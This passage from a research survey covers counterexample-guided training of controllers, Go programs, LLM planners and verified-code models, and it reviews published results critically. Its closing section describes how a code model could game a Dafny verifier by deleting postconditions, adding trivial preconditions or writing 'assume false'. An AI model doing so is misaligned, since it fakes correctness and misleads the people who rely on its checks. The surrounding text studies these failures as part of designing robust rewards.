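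The simulator places the obstacles at random in each episode, so the agent regularly faces new layouts. However, Goodall and Belardinelli counted violations during training and with the shield on, so the results don't show how safe the trained policy is by itself.

If the world model fails to predict a hazard, the imagined runs contain no counterexample and the shield detects no danger. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that the shield's risk estimates are reliable if the model is accurate enough, but the condition is strict. For their settings, the mismatch between predicted and real transitions, measured as KL divergence, must be at most about 0.0000045 in every state. The proof also requires about 1,300 imagined futures per decision, but they used 512. They acknowledge that the model may meet the accuracy condition only after the agent has explored the entire state space well enough.

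### Repair with a learned estimate of harm

*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (Boetius and Leue, 2024) adapts the repair loop used on the aircraft networks to reinforcement learning. Its counterexamples are starting states from which the agent's run becomes unsafe.

A violation many steps into a run depends on the environment as well as on the network's weights, so it may not be possible to calculate directly which weight changes would reduce it. Boetius and Leue therefore use a safety critic, a second network that estimates how much harm will follow from a state under the current policy. Retraining adjusts the agent until the critic's estimate is acceptable at every collected starting state.

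If the critic wrongly rates one of these states as safe, retraining does not push the agent to act differently there, and the next search can return the same counterexample. Boetius and Leue therefore repair the critic along with the agent. But the critic may forget old counterexamples as it learns new ones, and the loop may never end. Boetius and Leue left experiments to future work, so there are no violation rates or rewards to compare with the other methods, and no evidence on whether the repair would extend to new starting states.

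*SafeExplorer* (2026) examines agents that hand control to a learned recovery policy when they get into danger. The recovery policy succeeded 97% to 100% of the time on two simulated robots, but only 70% to 91% of the time on a third, Ant. Two methods that relied on recovery failed on Ant, with tens of thousands of falls. *SafeExplorer* attributes this to the agent repeatedly returning to danger because it never learns to avoid it unaided. However, PPO, a standard algorithm with no recovery policy, did about as badly, so unreliable recovery may be only part of the explanation.

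*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also combines a backup policy with a critic that determines when to use it. It has proven safety guarantees for environments with a finite number of states, including some in which the agent must learn the transition probabilities. The guarantees for the version with neural networks and a world model hold only "under correct model calibration".

### Starting before it is too late

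König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, use a verifier to choose where practice should begin. They use decision trees as policies and assume that the environment's equations are known. The verifier begins with the whole range of starting states and calculates, step by step, a set that contains every state the agent could reach. Any unsafe part of this set is the counterexample.

Starting practice in the unsafe region would be useless, because the accident has already happened by then. König and colleagues therefore trace the region back through the actions that led to it, by ten steps in a task where a cart has to balance a pole. Half of the new practice episodes start in these earlier regions, and the other half start in the usual states so that the agent doesn't forget what it has learned. The agent still has to discover a better action by trial and error.

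The verifier finds failures that ordinary testing would almost certainly miss. König and colleagues checked six cart-pole policies with nearly perfect average rewards and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. One failed from 12 of 100 million sampled starting states.

They also ran the control that Ji and Filieri's experiment lacked, in which the same loop of training and verification used only the usual starting states. In a second task, a car had to build up enough momentum to climb out of a valley within 200 steps.

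| Result | Before | Usual starting states only | With counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average steps proven safe | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
| Cart-pole: average reward | 496 | 477 | 423 |
| Car: runs ending in a full proof | none | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Car: average reward | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Most of the improvement on both tasks came without counterexamples. Their clearest benefit was speed. With them, the cart-pole policies reached about 85 proven steps after two rounds of training instead of ten. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 cart-pole runs with counterexamples, so the final difference may be understated, and none of these policies has a proof for all 200 steps.

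As with the flight controllers, the proofs make held-out cases unnecessary. But the cart-pole reward fell by 15% with counterexamples and by 4% without them. König and colleagues suggest this is because practice episodes ended at step 200, while the reward is measured over up to 500 steps.

The verifier can overestimate the set of states the agent can reach, so some counterexamples may not be real. This was rarely a problem in the car task, where 98.6% of the unproven starting regions contained a real failure.

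Kresse and colleagues' method finds both the action to change and its replacement. If no action at the failing step leads to safety, it goes back one step and looks for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer. It repeats this until it finds an action that works. In the earlier car example, it would go back from B to A and choose braking.

The method was tested on five cruise-control policies that had to avoid hitting the car ahead. It was given only the definition of a collision and full braking as the alternative action. It made all five policies provably safe and changed 12.6% of their behavior, and their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Fine-tuning a different type of network for 200,000 steps changed 41.4% of its behavior, and none of the resulting controllers avoided every collision in testing.

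Fine-tuning did produce provably safe controllers when Kresse and colleagues specified in advance the states from which a collision is unavoidable. But it changed 96.9% of the controllers' behavior, compared with 8.2% for their own method with the same information. On a smaller version of the task, their method took 3 seconds with this information and 163 seconds when it had to search backward from every failure without recording which states already made a collision unavoidable.

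## Simulated ships trained on scenarios that break the traffic rules

König and colleagues chose the states from which an agent should practice. Whether a ship breaks a traffic rule also depends on what other ships do, so Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2025), in *Falsification-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Motion Planning*, searched for whole scenarios in which a simulated ship would break the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. Each scenario included starting positions and a course for a second ship. Their search was a falsifier, which can find violations but cannot prove that none exist. They then trained the ship's controller on the scenarios they found.

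### A give-way rule in temporal logic

The traffic rules, called the COLREGs, distinguish three kinds of encounter between two powered ships. When two ships cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must give way by clearly changing course, while the second ship holds its course and speed. An overtaking ship must also give way, and two ships that meet head-on must both turn to starboard. Müller and colleagues trained a ship for the encounters in which it must give way.

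A program can't check for "clearly changing course" until someone defines it with numbers. In the paper's version of the crossing rule, once an encounter has lasted 50 seconds, the ship has 70 seconds to turn at least 20 degrees to starboard and 140 seconds to get off the collision course. Two ships are on a collision course if holding their courses and speeds would bring them within 900 meters of each other in the next seven minutes.

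Signal temporal logic (STL) is a language for rules about quantities that change over time. G[a, b] means "at every moment from a to b seconds from now", and F[a, b] means "at some moment" in that period. The crossing rule becomes

The rule applies at any time t in the first 1,000 seconds. If a crossing encounter lasts for the 50 seconds after t, the ship must have turned at least 20° to starboard at some point between 50 and 120 seconds after t. It must also be off the collision course at some point between 50 and 190 seconds after t.

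The arrow means "if … then" and ∧ means "and". G covers the whole 1,000-second run, and the times after the arrow count from the start of the encounter. A single run can break this rule, unlike the limits on accident probability in the previous section.

### Scoring a whole run

A search that learns only whether each run broke the rule has no way of knowing when it is getting close. STL therefore comes with a robustness score, which is positive when a run obeys the formula and negative when it breaks it. The score does for a whole run what the satisfaction function did for a single output of the aircraft networks. It follows from a few rules:

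- A basic condition scores its margin, such as the number of degrees turned beyond 20.
- "Not A" reverses the sign of A's score.
- "A or B" takes the larger score, and "A and B" takes the smaller.
- F takes the largest score in its period, and G takes the smallest.

Suppose the ship's largest turn in the permitted period is 32 degrees in one scenario, 23 in a second and 14 in a third. The turning condition then scores 12, 3 and −6. The ship passes in the first two scenarios, but the second has a lower score and is therefore closer to a violation, so the search should try variations of that one.

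Scores are only comparable if they use similar units. Müller and colleagues convert most margins to rough times, dividing each margin by how fast the quantity can change. At a top speed of 15 meters per second, a margin of 60 meters becomes 4 seconds. With a maximum acceleration of 0.12 meters per second squared, a speed margin of 0.6 meters per second becomes 5 seconds. Without the conversion, an "and" would compare 60 with 0.6, and only the speed margin would guide the search.

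### Encounters that never happen

The rule has the form "if A then B", where A is the encounter and B is the correct response. Logically this is the same as "not A or B", so its robustness is the larger of the scores for "not A" and B. A score of 3 could mean the ships narrowly avoided an encounter, or that they had one and one of them turned only just far enough. To find a violation, the search would have to bring the ships closer together in the first case and make the turn harder in the second.

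Müller and colleagues use a variant of STL that scores the two halves separately. If there is no encounter, the run satisfies the rule vacuously, and ρ_in measures how far the scenario was from having one. If there is an encounter, ρ_out measures how well the ship responded. The search then minimizes

ρ_in + M if there is no encounter, and ρ_out if there is one,

where M is a large number. With M = 1,000, a near-encounter with ρ_in = 3 scores 1,003, an encounter with a barely sufficient response scores 3, and a violation might score −6. The search first tries to create an encounter and only then tries to provoke a mistake.

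The second ship also has to obey the rules, because otherwise the search could provoke violations by making it behave recklessly. It holds its course and speed when it has the right of way, and turns to starboard when the ships meet head-on. Müller and colleagues limited the scenarios to two ships because, with three or more, one ship can have conflicting duties to the others and no legal move. A violation would then not be evidence about its controller.

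### From search to training

The training loop has four steps. The numbers are those in the settings that Müller and colleagues list:

1. After every 5,000 training steps, the method draws six random sets of starting positions and goals.
2. For each, it searches for a course for the second ship that makes the current controller break the rule. A course consists of 200 numbers, an acceleration and a turning command for each of 100 ten-second steps. The search samples ten courses, simulates them, and shifts its sampling toward those with the lowest scores. It stops when it finds a violation or after ten rounds.
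3. The six scenarios go into a pool of 100, replacing the oldest ones.
4. The ship practices on scenarios drawn from the pool, and PPO updates its controller.

The scenarios enter the pool even if the search ran out of rounds, so some are near misses rather than counterexamples. Each scenario leaves the pool after about 17 searches. SpecRepair kept all its counterexamples, but nothing in this method prevents the controller from failing again on an old one.

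The search can also take far more simulation than the training. Six searches of up to 100 runs each, with up to 100 steps per run, can add up to 60,000 simulated steps for every 5,000 steps of training.

Training uses only the sign of the robustness score. The ship receives a reward of 3 for handling an encounter correctly, −3 for breaking the rule, and 0 if there is no encounter. It also receives 3 for reaching its goal and −3 for coming too close to the other ship, plus smaller rewards for progress, a normal speed and a steady course. The method scores each encounter about 190 seconds after it begins rather than at the end of the run, which makes credit assignment easier.

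### More compliance, fewer arrivals

The baseline controller trained on 10,000 random scenarios, in which the second ship made small random changes to its speed and course. Müller and colleagues compared it with controllers trained using three different search methods: the evolutionary search described above (CMA-ES), particle swarm optimization and simulated annealing. They trained each version several times with different random seeds and tested it on two sets of 10,000 scenarios. One set was random and new to all the controllers. The other consisted of falsifying scenarios from the training pools. The ranges in the table cover the averages for the three search methods:

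| Result | Random: baseline | Random: falsification-trained | Falsifying: baseline | Falsifying: falsification-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance in real encounters | 78.3% | 89.2–90.0% | 35.9% | 71.7–73.3% |
| Scenarios with an encounter | 21.0% | 33.1–37.6% | 66.1% | 47.1–49.8% |
| Compliance, counting runs without an encounter | 95.7% | 96.3–96.6% | 57.6% | 86.7–86.8% |
| Goal reached | 75.1% | 44.3–46.7% | 30.6% | 26.3–27.4% |

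The first row is evidence that falsification training transfers to random scenarios. Those scenarios favored the baseline, which had trained on 10,000 others of the same kind. The falsification-trained ships still handled encounters with a randomly moving ship better, even though they had trained against a ship whose course a search had chosen to cause trouble. All three search methods gave nearly the same result, so the gain doesn't depend on the details of one optimizer.

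However, the gain is smaller than it appears in the first row. Both groups started from the same positions, but the falsification-trained ships got into 58% to 79% more encounters. Over 10,000 random scenarios, the baseline broke the rule in about 430 and the others in 340 to 370. Violations therefore fell by only 14% to 21%, although the rate per encounter fell by half. The two groups also faced different encounters. If the baseline tends to avoid easy encounters early, its remaining ones will be harder on average, and its 78.3% will make it look worse than it is.

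Müller and colleagues see the additional encounters as a good sign, because the ships interact more often in the way the rules prescribe. But the increase may instead come from how the reward is set. A ship gets as much reward for handling an encounter correctly as for reaching the goal, and none for avoiding one. Once it is good at giving way, it may therefore gain reward by sailing into situations where it must, which a real captain would usually avoid. Penalizing violations without rewarding correct responses would test this explanation, although it might also teach the ship to avoid encounters above all else.

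The drop in arrivals is harder to justify. The falsification-trained ships reached their goals in fewer than half of the random scenarios, compared with three-quarters for the baseline. Some of the drop may be unavoidable, because giving way takes time. The goals are 5 to 8 kilometers ahead, and a ship that keeps its starting speed covers 7.5 kilometers in the 1,000 seconds available, so a detour can make it run out of time. But most random scenarios contained no encounter, so giving way can't fully explain the drop.

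The training scenarios are a likely cause. They all came from a search for rule violations, so the ships had little practice at ordinary voyages. The obvious thing to try is mixing in random scenarios, as König and colleagues did with ordinary starting states. None of the ships is fit for use yet, since the baseline mishandles about one encounter in five and the others usually fail to arrive.

### Weaker evidence from the falsifying scenarios

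The gap in compliance is much larger on the falsifying scenarios, at 35.9% for the baseline against 71.7% to 73.3% for the falsification-trained ships. Extra encounters can't explain this gap, because the baseline had more of them. But these scenarios came from the training pools of the falsification-trained ships, so only those ships had practiced on such material. The result shows that training worked on roughly the kind of scenarios it used, much as the repaired aircraft networks did well on the points used for their repair.

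Even with this advantage, the falsification-trained ships broke the rule in more than a quarter of their encounters.

Neither test set measures how easily a new search could find violations by the fully trained ships, which matters most for safety. The random set contains few difficult scenarios, and the pools contain scenarios that the search found to be difficult for earlier versions of the controllers. Training may have removed those difficulties but left others or created new ones.

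### Fresh attacks on defended Go programs

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) shows how misleading old counterexamples can be. The researchers defended Go programs against a known attack, then trained new attackers against the defended versions. The counterexamples are games lost to these trained opponents, so they don't come from a formal tool or violate a formal specification. But the experiment has the same structure as a counterexample-guided loop, and it includes the final search for new counterexamples that the ship study lacks.

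In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. KataGo was the strongest open-source Go program in 2022 and far better than any human, but a program trained to attack it won 97% of their games. The attacker got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The attacker was otherwise weak enough for amateurs to beat, and people can easily learn to defend against its trick.

KataGo's developer responded by starting at most a few tenths of a percent of its practice games from positions that showed the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then continued training the attacker against the defended program, which raised the attacker's win rate from 0% to 92%. This training used 8% as much computing power as had gone into the defense.

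They next tried a full loop. For nine rounds, they trained the program against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved program. In each round, 18% of the program's games were against the attacker, and the rest were against itself to preserve its general skill. They also built a program on a vision transformer, a different type of network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's architecture. New attackers beat all of these programs. The amount of search in the table is the number of steps the defending program looks through before each move, and more search makes it stronger:

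| Defended program | New attacker | Search per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | New "gift" trick | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last attacker from the loop | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The "gift" trick exploits a different weakness. The program needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. All the other attacks are variations on the ring that differ in its size, its location and the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that a human defender would hardly notice these differences. The programs did not generalize across the variations even after training on many examples.

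Testing only on old attacks would not have revealed any of this, and would have made the defense look successful. With a moderate amount of search, the program from each round of the loop beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games, and it usually beat the earlier attackers too.

Training still made attacks less reliable and increased the computing power they required. The separately trained attacker won 81% of games when the program used 512 steps of search, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. The original attacker had won 97% at 4,096 steps against the undefended program. Learning to resist any one fixed attack also took little computing power. The loop spent 18 times as much computing power on finding attacks as on learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that a faster way to produce varied attacks might eventually make full protection possible.

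*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a later paper by Ju, Wu and colleagues, alternated KataGo's usual layers with transformer layers, which relate distant parts of the board to each other. On 24 recorded games from the original ring attacker, the chance of a successful attack fell from 70.4% to 23.9%, and the new network was also stronger in ordinary play. But these games don't test the network against an attacker trained to beat it. The vision transformer had also resisted the original attacker well, losing only 2.5% of games to it at 512 steps, but an attacker trained against it then won 78% at a much higher level of search.

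### Searching the finished ships

The Go results don't show that the ships would do equally badly. A Go attacker can make any legal move and adapts to the program's replies, while the second ship must follow the traffic rules on a course fixed in advance. Falsification training also ran a new search about every 5,000 steps, roughly a thousand times over a full run, compared with nine rounds for Go. But the Go programs started out far better at their task than the ships ever became. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because a program doesn't have to sacrifice ordinary strength to resist attacks, whereas a ship that gives way may arrive late.

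The missing test would take little compute for ships. Researchers could run the same search on each finished controller, including the baseline, from new starting positions and report how often it finds a violation. A search takes at most 100 short simulations, while one of the new Go attackers needed hundreds of days of processor time.

The search method matters too. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) compares attacks on reinforcement-learning agents trained to resist interference. Attack settings that worked well against one defense often failed against another, so testers have to tune the attack to each agent. The comparison included 432 settings of one attack, and an agent with good average results could still fail badly under a few of them. A ship trained against CMA-ES might likewise resist that search but still be easy to beat with another. Because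 Müller and colleagues already have three search methods, they could test each ship with the two it had not trained against.

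## Language models that write plans checked by a model checker

A language model writes its plans in sentences or code, so researchers translate each plan into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. A model checker can then test the automaton. A simulated ship's course doesn't need this translation because it is a list of numbers, which a program can score directly. Most of the studies that train on the model checker's results share a first author, Yunhao Yang, who is not the Yang of the flight-controller study.

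### From a written plan to an automaton

*Automaton-Based Representations of Task Knowledge from Generative Language Models* (Yang, 2022) introduced the translation. It used counterexamples to improve the questions put to a language model, without changing the model's weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023) used the translation to train Llama2-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters.

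In their main example, they asked the untrained model how to turn right at a traffic light. It gave five steps, in substance:

1. Watch the traffic light.
2. If it turns green, move forward.
3. Near the intersection, look left for traffic.
4. If nothing is coming from the left, check for pedestrians on the right.
5. If it is safe, turn right.

The model then rewrites its steps in a fixed vocabulary of ten observations, such as "car from left", and four actions (stop, turn left, turn right and go straight). It changes "if it is safe" to "if the pedestrian at right is not present". A parser turns each step into a state. In the state for step 4, for example, the plan waits while a car is coming from the left and otherwise moves to step 5.

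A second automaton, which people write in advance, describes which situations in the surroundings can follow which. The one for this intersection has five states, including a red light with a car coming from the left. The model checker, NuSMV, combines the two automata into pairs (p, q), where p is a state of the surroundings and q is a state of the plan. A pair can change to (p′, q′) only if the surroundings can change from p to p′ and the plan moves from q to q′ when p holds. With five states for the surroundings and six for the plan, there are at most 30 pairs, so NuSMV can easily search them all.

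### A check that goes out of date

The fifth of the 15 traffic rules is

G((car from left or pedestrian at right) → not turn right),

where G means "always". NuSMV found that the plan breaks this rule, and returned a run of three pairs:

- At step 4, no car is coming from the left, so the plan moves on to step 5.
- At step 5, the light has turned red and a car is coming from the left. This step depends only on pedestrians, and there are none on the right, so the vehicle turns right.
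- The plan ends, with the vehicle in the other car's path.

Each instruction sounds sensible by itself, and Yang and colleagues argue that a human reader would be unlikely to notice the problem. After training, the model wrote a plan that checks for cars and pedestrians together immediately before turning, and this plan passed all 15 rules.

### Ranking plans by the rules they satisfy

To produce training data, the method samples several plans for each task, checks each plan against every rule, and compares the plans in pairs. The plan that satisfies more rules is the preferred one. About 3,000 such pairs went into direct preference optimization (DPO). For a preferred plan A and a rejected plan B, the loss is

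−log σ(βΔ), with Δ = log(P(A)/P(B)) − log(P₀(A)/P₀(B)).

P is a plan's probability under the model in training, and P₀ is its probability under the original model. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the loss responds to Δ. For example, if β is 1 and the original model was equally likely to write either plan, the loss starts at 0.69. If training then makes A four times as likely as B, Δ is log 4 and the loss falls to 0.22.

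This formula includes no part of the violating run. The run only marks a rule as failed, which lowers the number of rules the plan satisfies, and that number only decides which plan is A. Two plans that satisfy 14 and 8 rules give the same kind of signal as two that satisfy 9 and 8. The model can learn to check for cars later only if preferred plans tend to do so.

The count is also a crude measure of safety. The run above also breaks rules 9 and 11, because they too forbid turning right in front of a car from the left, so a single mistake breaks three of the 15 rules. The retrained plan satisfies at least four rules vacuously, because they restrict left turns and driving straight on, and the plan does neither.

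Training raised the share of satisfied rules from 60% to above 90%, or from about 9 of the 15 rules to about 14. The share rose on both the training tasks and the validation tasks, which Yang and colleagues kept out of training. In a driving simulator, the model's plans also satisfied each of the five tested rules more often after training. But the 15 rules and the models of the surroundings were the same throughout, so the result shows generalization only to new driving tasks. The researchers expected some overfitting to driving and considered it useful.

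A plan that passes more rules can also be less cautious. For a left turn, the original plan was to wait for a green arrow and then for oncoming traffic to clear. It broke rule 12, which limits turning without a green arrow, perhaps because the arrow could go out during the wait. The retrained plan is to turn as soon as the arrow is green, without checking for oncoming cars. It passes every rule because none requires that check when the arrow is green, but it no longer guards against drivers who run a red light.

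### Keeping only the plans that pass

In *Joint Verification and Refinement of Language Models for Safety-Constrained Planning*, Yang, Ward and colleagues (2024) had a language model write Python programs that call a robot's functions. A parser converts the code into an automaton using fixed rules for words such as "if" and "while", so the language model no longer has to rewrite its own plan. The paper also uses a simpler model of the surroundings, in which any combination of observations can follow any other. This avoids leaving out a dangerous sequence but may include impossible ones.

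One program for a right turn stopped for a pedestrian and then drove on without checking again. The counterexample was a second pedestrian arriving after the stop. The earlier right turn had much the same fault. In this method, the counterexample goes to the user, who can write a better example for the prompt. Supervised fine-tuning uses only programs that pass every rule as targets. It doesn't use failed programs even as examples of what to avoid, whereas the 2023 method could also train on a plan that broke some rules, if it broke fewer than another plan.

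Fine-tuning on 100 passing programs raised the probability of satisfying the rules to nearly 100% on separate driving tasks. Giving the model one example in the prompt, without fine-tuning, worked about as well. Fine-tuning may therefore have little advantage over a good prompt when there are only a few fixed rules.

### What the proof leaves out

A proof about the automaton applies to the robot only if the translation is right. The 2023 paper includes NuSMV code for its right-turn plans. The code for the original plan checks for a car from the right, although the plan specifies the left. In the code for the retrained plan, the turn comes one step after the check. Read literally, this code breaks rule 5, because a car can arrive between the two. The paper's mathematical definition avoids the problem by treating the check and the turn as simultaneous. A real vehicle needs time to turn, so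 the definition leaves out some of the danger the rule is meant to prevent.

Python removes some of this ambiguity, but the automaton still depends on what each function means. *RepV* (Yang, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) lists a drone function that returns "true" while the drone is within its altitude limit, but the printed plan stops the drone when the function returns "true". If the description were correct, the drone would have stopped at its first check, satisfying the altitude rule because it had hardly left the ground. The drone flew the planned square, so the function probably returned "true" when the drone was outside the limit.

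The rules can be wrong as well. Rule 4 of the 2023 study requires a car that sees a stop sign to stop eventually, so a car that stops only after driving through the intersection satisfies it. One of the 2024 rules forbids the robot from stopping in the next step if it sees a stop sign and no cars or pedestrians. The aim was presumably to prevent needless waiting, but training on this rule rewards ignoring stop signs on an empty road.

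The proofs also assume that every action succeeds and that the model of the surroundings includes every change that can happen. To extend their guarantee to real roads, Yang and colleagues showed that an object detector was about equally accurate on simulated and real images. This is evidence of similar behavior in both settings, but a detector that misses the same share of cars in simulation and on real roads can cause the same violations in both.

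Safe plans can become unsafe when joined, for example if one ends just as a pedestrian appears and the next begins by driving. The 2024 study proved that a sequence of safe plans is safe if no handover between them causes a violation.

### New robots and new rules

The 2024 study also tested its driving model on a robot dog that had to find a target and send a signal. The probability of satisfying the rules rose by an average of 30% on the new robots. One of the dog's rules, "if there is a person, do not navigate next", restates the pedestrian rule. Another rule, which prohibited signaling before finding the target, was less like the driving rules. The test used only 20 programs per task, so the individual estimates are rough.

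A stricter comparison appears in Yang, Hong and colleagues (2025), *LAD-VF*. Their own method changes the prompt and leaves the weights alone. A language model reads the share of broken rules and suggests better instructions. They compared it with the 2023 fine-tuning method on a driving robot and then on two robots with different rules. The scores are the share of rules satisfied:

| Method | Driving robot | Indoor robot | Robot arm |
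|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt only | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| Examples written by people | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuning on ranked plans | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Optimized prompt | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.85 |

Fine-tuning raised the score by 0.45 on the driving robot, but less than half of that gain carried over to the other two (0.20 and 0.15), while the optimized prompt remained nearly as good. The arm had one rule and 20 tasks, so if each task produced one plan, a gain of 0.15 is three plans. The baseline is also uncertain, because the same method scored only 0.01 in another driving comparison in the paper.

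*RepV* tests whether training helps a model follow a rule given in its prompt. A model checker first labels 400 driving plans. A small network then learns to predict when a language model's judgment of a plan agrees with the model checker, and the network's confidence determines which plans to use for fine-tuning or DPO. The violating run affects the planner even less directly here, since a learned estimate replaces the model checker's verdict. The resulting planners still complied with new rules for a robot dog and a drone more often than planners trained with two ordinary kinds of fine-tuning. The advantage was 10% to 20% across all the robots, and larger on these two new ones.

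These results suggest some transfer to new safety rules, but the robot, the task and the rule all changed at once. None of the studies kept the robot and tasks the same while training on some rules and testing on others. Such a test would also have to put similar rules together in either the training set or the test set, since training on rule 5 also covers most of rule 9.

### How much detail helps

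Research on classical planning problems tests more directly how much a checker's explanation helps. These problems are written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which specifies the preconditions and effects of every action. A domain, such as stacking blocks, is a family of problems with the same actions. The validator VAL runs a plan step by step and reports any action whose preconditions fail.

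Verma, La and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Plan*, trained models to write out the state before and after each action. During training, one version learned only whether each action was valid, and another learned which precondition had failed or which effect was wrong. Neither received feedback during the test. The results for Llama-3-8B were:

| Domain | Before training | Valid or invalid | Detailed errors |
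|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 28% | 89% | 94% |
| Blocks with disguised names | 1% | 49% | 64% |
| Package delivery | 11% | 72% | 79% |

GPT-4 showed the same pattern. With 100 test problems per domain, the smaller differences could be chance, but detailed errors gave better results in all six comparisons. This is fairly good evidence that the usual practice of reducing errors to a verdict discards useful information. The results don't establish transfer to new domains, because they include no run with one of the three domains left out of training.

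Belcamino, Attolino and colleagues (2026) tested new domains in *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning*. They trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on ten domains, first on example plans and then by reinforcement learning with VAL. The reward was 1 for a valid plan, 0.1 for a plan that ran but missed the goal, −0.1 for a plan with a failed precondition, and 0 for an unreadable plan, so an unreadable plan scored higher than one that failed a single precondition. Half a pass of reinforcement learning raised the share of valid plans from 51.9% to 80.1% on new problems in the ten domains, close to the 82.9% from three passes of training on example plans alone.

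On 500 problems from two new domains, every version scored 0%. The plans went in circles without reaching the goal, though they rarely broke preconditions. Many of them would have satisfied a rule that only forbids unsafe actions, which is a reason to be careful with the compliance scores on new robots.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models*, used a planner to check training preferences. Their models translate a description into a PDDL problem, and a conventional planner searches for the solution. Each DPO pair contains a correct translation and a version that a script has damaged. A validator and the planner confirm that the damaged version is unsolvable or leads to a much worse plan. The rejected examples are real failures, but not necessarily mistakes the model would make. The method uses the planner's error messages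 only for repairs after training.

Among translations the planner could read, the share it could solve rose from 9.7% to 80.1% for Llama 3.1-8B but fell from 37.5% to 29.7% for GPT-OSS-20B. The results do not separate the effects of DPO and supervised fine-tuning. The test problems came from the same 13 domains as the training data.

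## Rewarding code models for each proof obligation they meet

Verma and colleagues found that models planned better when trained on which precondition had failed than when trained only on whether each action was valid. A program verifier gives similar detail about code by listing the proof obligations it could not establish. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this list into a graded reward for reinforcement learning.

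### A program and its proof

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. This Dafny method searches an array for a number:

```
method Search(items: array<int>, target: int) returns (pos: int)
  ensures 0 <= pos <= items.Length                            // P1
  ensures pos < items.Length ==> items[pos] == target         // P2
  ensures forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> items[j] != target     // P3
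{
  pos := 0;
  while pos < items.Length && items[pos] != target
    invariant 0 <= pos <= items.Length                        // I1
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < pos ==> items[j] != target // I2
  {
    pos := pos + 1;
  }
}
```

It returns the first position that holds the target, or the array's length if the target is absent.

The three "ensures" lines are the specification. They are postconditions, which must hold when the method finishes. P1 requires the result to be in range, P2 requires the target to be at that position if the result is inside the array, and P3 rules out an earlier match. A specification can also have preconditions, which must hold before the method starts.

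The implementation is the code that runs. The two "invariant" lines are proof annotations, which have no effect on the running program. Dafny needs them because it can't check a loop separately for every possible number of iterations. A loop invariant is a claim that holds before the loop starts and after every iteration. Once the loop ends, Dafny can use only the invariants and the fact that the loop's condition is now false. Here that is enough, because I1 gives P1, I2 gives P3, and the condition being false gives P2.

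### A failed proof is not a counterexample

If I2 is missing, the method still returns the right answer for every array, but Dafny can no longer prove P3. It reports the line and the kind of obligation that failed, in this case a postcondition.

Now suppose I2 is back, but the code starts with pos := 1 and so skips the first element. For the array [5] and the target 5, the method returns 1, which means "absent". This input is a counterexample, but Dafny's message would be much like the previous one, except that it would identify an invariant that may not hold when the loop starts. Because the message would not show whether the code or the proof is at fault, Sun and colleagues train a model to write the missing program state.

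Ma and colleagues give an example in which the code was correct from the start and the model had to prove it. The method checks whether a value occurs exactly once in an array. The model first added a false invariant, that the running count never exceeds one, and removed it after receiving Dafny's report. The proof still failed because Dafny did not infer that the first i elements are the whole array once i equals the array's length. An assertion stating this completed the proof.

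### Counting obligations

Ma and colleagues train models on two tasks. In annotation repair, the model receives a specification and a correct implementation and writes the annotations. In code generation, it receives only the specification and writes both the code and the proof. The model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, execute the program and submit versions, and its best submission counts.

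The reward sorts obligations into five categories: postconditions, preconditions, safety (such as staying within an array's bounds), loop invariants and termination. Before the episode starts, the environment removes the part that the model has to write and counts the obligations this leaves open. If N_c is the count for category c, and the verifier reports e_c failures of that kind in a submission, the category's score is

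r_c = max(0, N_c − e_c) / N_c.

The obligation ratio Ω is the weighted average of these scores over the categories that the task includes:

Ω = Σ w_c r_c / Σ w_c.

In code generation, the weight w_c is 1.0 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety, and 0.25 for invariants and termination. In annotation repair, invariants have the highest weight. A submission that does not compile gets zero.

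The search method has three postconditions. Without I2, one of them fails, so Ω = 2/3. If the task also had two safety obligations and the submission met both, Ω would be (1.0 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1)/1.5 ≈ 0.78.

Fixing the number of proof obligations in advance prevents a model from padding its score with easy ones. If the total depended on the model's submission, the model could add the invariant "true", which holds in any loop, and earn credit for it.

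Annotation repair adds hidden probes, which are annotations from a reference proof. The environment inserts them into the submission as assertions to check whether the model's own annotations are strong enough to prove them. In the search method, I2 could be a probe. The environment doesn't insert probes as loop invariants, because a verifier can assume a loop's invariants while checking that an iteration preserves them, so the probe would help prove itself. Ma and colleagues compared the two approaches on submissions with only trivial invariants, which passed most probes inserted as invariants but only about a third as many inserted as assertions.

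Ma and colleagues discard the many reference annotations that hold without any proof work. This leaves most programs in DafnyBench, their main collection of Dafny programs, with no probes, so the probes matter mainly for the harder proofs.

### Passing by changing the question

A verifier checks a program against whatever specification the submission contains. A model could therefore delete P3 and return the array's length immediately, or add a precondition that the array must be empty. It could also write "assume false", which lets Dafny prove anything from a contradiction.

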